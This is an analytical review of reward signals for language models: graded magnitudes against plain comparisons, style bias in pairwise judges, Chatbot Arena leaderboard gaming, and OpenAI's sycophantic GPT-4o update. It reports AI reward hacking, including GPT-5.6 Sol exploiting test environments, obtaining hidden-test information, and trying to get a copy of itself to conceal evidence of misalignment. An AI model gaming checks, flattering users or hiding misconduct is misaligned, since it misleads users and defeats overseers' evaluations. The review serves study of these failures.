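*COBALT* (2026) gave language models feedback from faulty test cases and let them revise their code but not the tests. Even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy the incorrect feedback. Adding examples with faulty feedback to the training data reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained.

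## Asking raters how much better, not only which is better

A written comment can describe both what is wrong with an answer and how much the problem matters, but a number can record how much it matters with far less effort. Most of the methods above discard such numbers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that training needs them, and they want raters to report how much better one response is than another.

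### What comparisons leave undetermined

A developer releases one model that has to answer every prompt, so Whitfill and Slocum consider preferences between whole models. They prove that if a training method receives only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, it cannot always find the model the developer likes best. The proof needs two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. They answer every other prompt identically.
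2. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better. One cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2.
3. Because the developers agree on every prompt, they produce the same comparisons, however many they make.
4. A training method that receives the same data makes the same choice, so it picks the wrong model for one of the developers.

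In the paper's numerical example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B does better on two other prompts through spelling and style, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 99.6.

The problem arises only when the developer must trade quality on one prompt for quality on another. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would identify it. To see whether such trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out prompts during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start. This fits their account, though the loss on a held-out pair can also rise because the model generalises badly or because the label is wrong.

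The proof also covers only comparisons within a prompt. Raters could instead say whether correcting the medical answer matters more than correcting two spelling mistakes. This judgment would still be ordinal, but the two developers in the proof would disagree about it, so the training method would receive different data. The theorem therefore shows that comparisons within a prompt are not enough, but not that raters have to supply numbers.

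### How cheap wins could produce gaming

If training counts every win equally, a policy can raise its score by winning the easiest comparisons. In the example, replacing model A with model B adds two wins and removes one, while the real value drops by 99.6. This would be gaming even though the raters ordered every pair correctly. Style is a likely source of easy wins, because a policy can polish its answer to almost any prompt, while few prompts give it a dangerous error to correct.

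Whitfill and Slocum argue for this mechanism but do not demonstrate it, since none of their experiments trains a policy until its win rate rises while its real value falls. They cite earlier findings that preference training can reward length, polish and flattery, and they suggest that ordinal data is a deeper cause.

Recording magnitudes would make this kind of gaming harder but wouldn't rule it out. At 0.2 each, 500 improvements in style are worth as much as the medical correction, so a policy that makes 501 of them still scores higher than one that makes the correction. Magnitudes also reintroduce errors in the size of rewards, which ordinal feedback partly protects against. If a rater greatly overvalues one confident answer, that answer can outweigh hundreds of real improvements.

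### Measuring improvements in money

Ratings of how much better one response is than another have to be comparable across prompts. A five-point scale does not guarantee this, but five dollars is always five times as much as one. Whitfill and Slocum therefore used willingness to pay, a standard technique in economics, and asked labellers the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one.

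Five labellers made over 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from an Anthropic dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They reported that each judgement took about 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one pair with a high value (6.34), one response explained common data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another with a low value (0.13), both explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative.

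If the payments are accurate for every pair of responses, a reward model can learn scores whose differences match them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the total score then finds the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that the values of different prompts add up, and that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying.

The actual data fall short of this ideal. The labellers named amounts but paid nothing. The researchers cite evidence from economics that real and hypothetical payments usually do not differ much, but they did not check this for chatbot answers. For some judgements, they did not ask for amounts of money and instead gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and asked for other values relative to it. The labellers were students and freelancers, who may value a medical correction differently from the developer in the theorem or a patient who relies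 on the answer.

Labellers also use different scales, so the researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation. This can remove the information that payments were meant to add. Suppose one labeller sees only medical errors and offers 50, 100 and 150, while another sees only spelling mistakes and offers 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Division turns both sets into 1.22, 2.45 and 3.67, so a spelling mistake counts as much as a medical error. Giving every labeller a similar mixture of prompts would largely avoid this, but the division would still hide any differences in how strongly labellers care on average.

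Only one labeller judged each training pair, so individual errors did not average out within a pair. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. If agreement means choosing the same response, random guessing would have given 50%.

### Training on payments

To use payments without a separate reward model, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO's loss to

loss = (difference in implicit reward − payment)²

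They call this version cardinal DPO, or CDPO. On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit rewards predicted payments with 55.92% less squared error than ordinary DPO's. The researchers take this as evidence that payments contain information that comparisons lack.

The test favours CDPO because CDPO is trained to reduce this error and DPO is not. If a labeller offers 1 for the better response, a model that predicts a gap of 3 has a squared error of 4, while a model that predicts no gap has an error of 1, even though only the first model identifies the better response. Even training on random payments could reduce the error, because it would teach a model to predict gaps near the average payment. A better comparison would first rescale DPO's predictions to fit the payments.

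A more direct experiment tested whether payments for single prompts predict a choice between whole models. Labellers judged three prompts on which two models differed and then said which model they preferred. CDPO identified the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.

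This is good evidence that payments help with trade-offs. It also suggests that plain comparisons usually lead to the right choice on ordinary prompts. The advantage of payments may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers piloted several set-ups and expanded one that looked promising.

### DPO and its cardinal version

Another experiment comes close to the comparison missing from the gold-model studies. A gold reward model scored pairs of responses. DPO was trained on which response scored higher, and CDPO on the exact difference in score. CDPO's average gold reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. CDPO's advantage in ordering held-out pairs was largest when the two gold scores were furthest apart.

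However, the experiment changed both the labels and the loss. CDPO's loss has a target gap, but so does the loss of IPO, which uses only comparisons and declined less than DPO. Including IPO would have helped separate the effect of the magnitudes from that of the loss. Whitfill and Slocum also don't report the gold reward at equal KL divergence or test whether it eventually falls, so the experiment measures efficiency and final quality, not over-optimisation.

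They then trained both methods on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

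CDPO did better on substance and worse on style, as expected from the argument about easy wins. But both methods ordered fewer than half of the substance pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The difference on style amounts to one pair in nine, and the paper gives no error ranges for these results. The results are also sensitive to β, which is 0.1 in the table. With β at 0.01, CDPO ordered 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ordered 34% correctly.

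The first five rows test how each model's implicit reward orders existing responses, so they don't show whether either policy wrote more polished but less useful answers. Arena-Hard tests new responses, and CDPO's win rate there was 55% higher than DPO's, but on the benchmark's 500 prompts this is equivalent to an increase from about 19 wins to about 30. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, CDPO scored 33.7% and DPO 33.3%, so there was little sign that CDPO corrected more factual errors.

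### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Payments are an unusual way to measure how much better one response is than another. Developers more often use ratings, but they usually collect ratings and comparisons on different responses, so the two are hard to compare. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, collected both on the same responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which of two responses was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses.

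The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Part of this agreement may come from the same people giving both. Comparisons also recorded finer distinctions, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating.

The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The ratings model learned to predict the helpfulness rating. The comparison models used three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The plain version did not use the strength of the preference. The margin version subtracted 1, 2 or 3 from the score gap before computing the loss, so a stronger preference required a larger gap. The weighted version multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if a "much better" pair had appeared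 three times.

| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then plain comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The plain comparison model did slightly worse than the ratings model, but weighting comparisons by strength of preference nearly closed the gap. This modestly supports Whitfill and Slocum, since recording how much better a response was did help. The margin version used the same information and gained nothing overall, so how training uses the strength also matters. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them. The best model used both ratings and comparisons, and extrapolating its weights further in the direction the comparisons had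 moved them raised its score to 94.1.

These differences are small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among several saved versions of each model, which tends to inflate the results. The data were also not perfectly matched. The ratings covered about 10,000 prompts, but the researchers discarded comparisons on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 6,766 pairs for training. Removing the filter for wide disagreement lowered the best combination's score from 93.7 to 92.7, as large a drop as removing the weighting by strength.

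Pairs made from the ratings worked less well than real comparisons. Using these pairs for the second stage of training gave an accuracy of 92.9, compared with 93.7 for real comparisons. DPO also did better with real comparisons, reaching 52.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 47.7% with converted ratings. Asking people to compare responses therefore produced information that could not be recovered from their separate ratings.

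Annotators also wrote reasons for their choices, but training a model to write these reasons before its verdict reduced its accuracy to 88.1, from 90.0 when it learned only to name the better response. Ye and Benton, by contrast, found that critiques helped. Wang and colleagues caution that their own dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure.

### Policies trained on the combined model

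The matched comparison covers only the reward models. Wang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with their best model, which had learned from both ratings and comparisons. They did not train matching policies with the ratings model and the comparison model, so the study cannot show which is easier to game.

One algorithm, REINFORCE, raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 55.7% to 85.0%, and the policy's responses became 27% longer. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 38.1% to 57.6%, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra text was useful. This is some evidence against simple padding, but language models judged both benchmarks, and the study includes no gold reward whose decline could reveal over-optimisation.

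The DPO policies give a narrower test of preference strength. On Arena-Hard, plain DPO scored 52.8%, the margin version 52.6% and the weighted version 52.9%, differences well within the margin of error. Recording strength improved the reward model but made no measurable difference to these policies. The weights also went no higher than 3, far below the 500 to 1 ratio in the medical example, so this experiment doesn't test whether large differences in importance matter.

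### Ratings that train an agent only by their order

Even when raters use a numerical scale, training need not treat the numbers as magnitudes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) asks people to put each attempt by a simulated robot in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Its method, R4, takes one attempt from each class and ranks them by the total reward that the reward model predicts. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the classes. For example, if the attempts belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is 2/3. R4 uses a smooth approximation to the ranking so that the model can learn from this error.

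An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), pushes the predicted rewards of all attempts in a class towards the same value. R4 requires only that attempts in better classes have higher total predicted rewards. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, when ratings are error-free, a reward function minimizes R4's loss if and only if it puts the classes in the right order.

This guarantee does not establish how much better one attempt is than another. For bad, neutral and good attempts, totals of 0, 1 and 2 and totals of 0, 1 and 200 fit the ratings equally well, but two such scales can favour opposite policies, as in Weng's example. The agent then maximises the learned totals, so it is again optimising a scalar reward whose scale the ratings did not determine.

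In tests where a computer generated every label from the task's true reward, R4 matched or beat RbRL and three comparison-based methods on six robot tasks. It reached a significantly higher final score than all of them on four tasks and learned significantly faster on three. All methods received the same number of labels, but each comparison involves two clips, so human raters would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparison-based methods.

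However, the simulated ratings were very informative. On a walking task, the computer initially sorted attempts into 16 classes, some of them only 10 points wide on a scale of 1,000. People might not be able to see such small differences, and a single comparison contains far less information than such a rating. R4 also used its own method to choose which attempts to label, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of ratings, which HelpSteer2-Preference tried to do.

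The researchers also collected 100 ratings per task from eight people, who used between 4 and 12 classes. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and scored higher than those trained with RbRL on both tasks, a robot arm and a hopping robot. The human study did not include a comparison-based method.

Random errors caused R4 little trouble. On one task, it did about as well with 80% of the ratings moved by one class as RbRL did with 10% moved. Kharyal and colleagues show that R4 can still learn the correct order if better attempts receive higher ratings on average. This condition fails if raters consistently prefer a gamed attempt to an honest one.

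These experiments come closer to measuring gaming than the other two studies do, because the agent trained on a learned reward while the researchers judged it by the task's true reward. The researchers also plotted total learned reward against total true reward for three tasks, and they report a meaningful relationship for R4. But they did not test whether true performance eventually fell as the learned reward kept rising.

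Another reason for caution is that a learned reward that orders past attempts more accurately can produce a worse policy. On a running task, the reward learned by the comparison-based method PEBBLE scored 0.88 for ordering accuracy and R4's scored 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true reward. Yet the agent trained with R4 finished with an average true reward of 748, against 464 for PEBBLE. This fits the weak link between accuracy and quality in the DPO experiments.

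## Gaming of comparisons, user votes and pass/fail checks

Random errors in the ratings had little effect on R4. Comparisons, votes and pass/fail checks can also have errors that consistently favour something a policy can produce, such as a confident tone.

### Style and the pairwise judge

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a language model is easier to mislead when it compares two answers or when it scores each one separately from 1 to 7. They used chatbots' answers to the 80 open-ended questions in the MT-Bench benchmark and four judge models, two small and two large. For each pair of answers, they recorded which one the judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, long-winded or sycophantic, with instructions to keep the facts and any mistakes unchanged. They counted a preference as flipped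 if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

| Change to the losing answer | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| More long-winded | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not reliably harder to distract. In comparisons, the small Llama judge flipped its choice 33% of the time and the large one 38%, while the small Qwen judge flipped 38% of the time and the large one 32%.

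A flip is not necessarily a mistake, because MT-Bench has no correct ranking and some readers may prefer the rewritten answer. A neutral paraphrase would have been a useful control, since any rewriting might cause some flips.

Another experiment in the paper avoids the first problem. It used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check, and the judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the instructions. When an answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, the two large judges became much less accurate at comparing it with a fully compliant answer. When they scored each answer separately, their accuracy stayed about the same. Separate scoring therefore resisted the assertive tone while still detecting differences between answers.

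### Why near-ties are vulnerable

Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is the sum of its substance and its style. Two answers each have substance worth 5 points, and one has an assertive tone that adds 0.3. If the judge scores them separately in whole numbers, both get 5. If it has to choose between them, the assertive answer may win every time, because only the tone differs. A 2-point difference in substance would outweigh the tone.

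The judges' use of ties fits this explanation. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, the judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of the same pairs. Rounding may explain part of this difference. Tripathi and colleagues describe the scores as whole numbers but also as averages weighted by the judge's probability for each number, and unrounded averages would rarely be exactly equal.

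Near-ties are common in training, and a policy can add an assertive tone to almost any answer. But unrounded separate scores would not remove the incentive to do so, because GRPO would enlarge a gap of 0.3 between otherwise equal answers. Tripathi and colleagues showed that irrelevant features sway comparisons more easily than separate scores, but they tested judges on finished text and did not train a policy, so their results do not show that training on comparisons produces more gaming. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, training with a pairwise judge produced better images than training with separate scores.

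### Swapped order, ties and better judges

Tripathi and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tournaments, but the flips still happened. Swapping the order cancels a preference for position but not a preference for assertive answers.

Allowing ties did not help much either, because the judges rarely declared one. A developer could instead impose ties by ignoring comparisons in which the judge is nearly undecided, much as clustering ignores small differences between scores, but this would also discard some real improvements.

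Better judges might help more. Tripathi and colleagues found that a larger judge was more consistent. On another dataset, a Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of samples, compared with 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. They also suggest, but did not test, having judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposes judging several qualities separately, with an Elo rating for each. This significantly improved evaluations by language models, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those by crowd workers. Telling a judge what to look for may not be enough, since Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model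 judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction-following.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that less than 1% biased training data is enough to create a significant bias. Models can exploit these preferences to rise on public leaderboards. Tripathi and colleagues simulated this by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive. The models climbed considerably when judges compared answers, and less when the ranking came from separate scores.

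### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these ordinal votes and ranks the models by the resulting numerical scores, which developers compete to raise.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. They found that a few developers had tested many private versions and could then publish only the one that did best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 versions then published one model, which took second place.

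Publishing only the best of several scores favours lucky versions. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena, the site's operator, correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17. But this does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that chance.

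The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. Arena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points per score. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

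New votes correct for luck but not for a style that voters overvalue, because the new voters have the same tastes. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of another model. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Arena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This assumes that voters prefer the better version.

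The Llama 4 release gave reason to doubt that assumption. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the site as saying that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site said Meta should have made this clearer, and said it would add the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Willison also criticises the site's response to Singh and colleagues for not addressing the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the winner.

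### Training on the voters' prompts

Developers whose models appear on the site also receive its users' prompts, which can help them prepare for later votes. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To estimate the benefit, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from the site. On Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

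Singh and colleagues see this as evidence of overfitting to the leaderboard. Arena points out that GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment does not measure human votes. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the answers were no better, because practice at writing chat answers could make them much better without raising a multiple-choice score. The experiment does show that data from the site can more than double a model's win rate without improving its general knowledge.

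### Correcting votes for style

The site's operators have tried to separate style from substance since 2024, when they published under the name LMSYS. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when they controlled for the length of answers and their Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. This kind of correction adds a term to the difference d in the Bradley-Terry formula. For length, it becomes

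d = score of A − score of B + c × (length of A − length of B)

Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the scores and c together. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which requires a d of 0.41. If the fit attributes 0.30 of this to A's longer answers, the difference in scores is 0.11, and A would win about 53% of votes if both models wrote answers of equal length.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the correction to emojis and emotional tone. LMArena cautions that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with a better answer, in which case the correction could remove credit for quality. The correction also covers only measured features, so a model could still win votes with invented details or unjustified confidence.

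Other leaderboards have the same problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that corrects for an answer's length, Markdown and loading time. The right correction may differ between uses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

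The changelog also describes efforts to remove other errors. In September 2025 Arena began to discard votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous. In May 2026 it started counting votes from contests it had inserted into ordinary chats, and found two biases in those votes. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on uncorrected votes still rewards the biases.

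Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who offers early access on the site must confirm that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but a developer can still select the version whose style voters like best.

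In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for agents that uses users' behaviour, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt, as well as votes. One of its scores originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to assess every turn it can judge. The changelog does not mention any developer exploiting the flaw, but a policy trained on the original score could have raised it by making easy mistakes and then fixing them.

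### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which is categorical feedback on a single answer. OpenAI used this feedback in training an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

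OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI says such a signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

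For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.58. At 50%, they get 0.65 and 0.70. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the weight on user feedback passes 40%, even though neither signal has changed. Each user chose between only two verdicts, but the policy trained on a numerical reward that combined those verdicts with the primary signal.

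Thumbs data were one of several suspected causes. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used memory, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs data probably contributed, but neither explanation rests on a published experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much.

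Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But those user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good. In this case, the testers' vague comments in ordinary language were a better warning than a large number of binary votes.

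### Passing a test without solving the task

A model can pass an automated pass/fail check without doing the task, even though flattery and assertiveness don't affect the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR's main measurement was unusable.

METR gives models software tasks and estimates a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, for example to get information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected such cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

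| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The interval is so wide because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The cheating rate may also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

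METR evaluated a finished model and did not compare training on pass/fail checks with training on other feedback. The figures therefore cannot show what caused the cheating or whether different feedback would have reduced it.

The GRPO formula does show how training could reinforce such behaviour. Suppose only one of eight attempts at a *Countdown-Code* puzzle passes, and it does so by rewriting the test. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. If four other attempts pass honestly, each of the five gets 0.77. The push towards cheating is therefore strongest on the hardest tasks, where honest solutions are rare.

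One defence is to hide the tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden ones. Another is to look for cheating and count it as failure, as METR does. This works only when somebody detects the cheating, and if developers train on the detector's output, the policy can learn to game the detector too.

METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. However, in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if a future model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.
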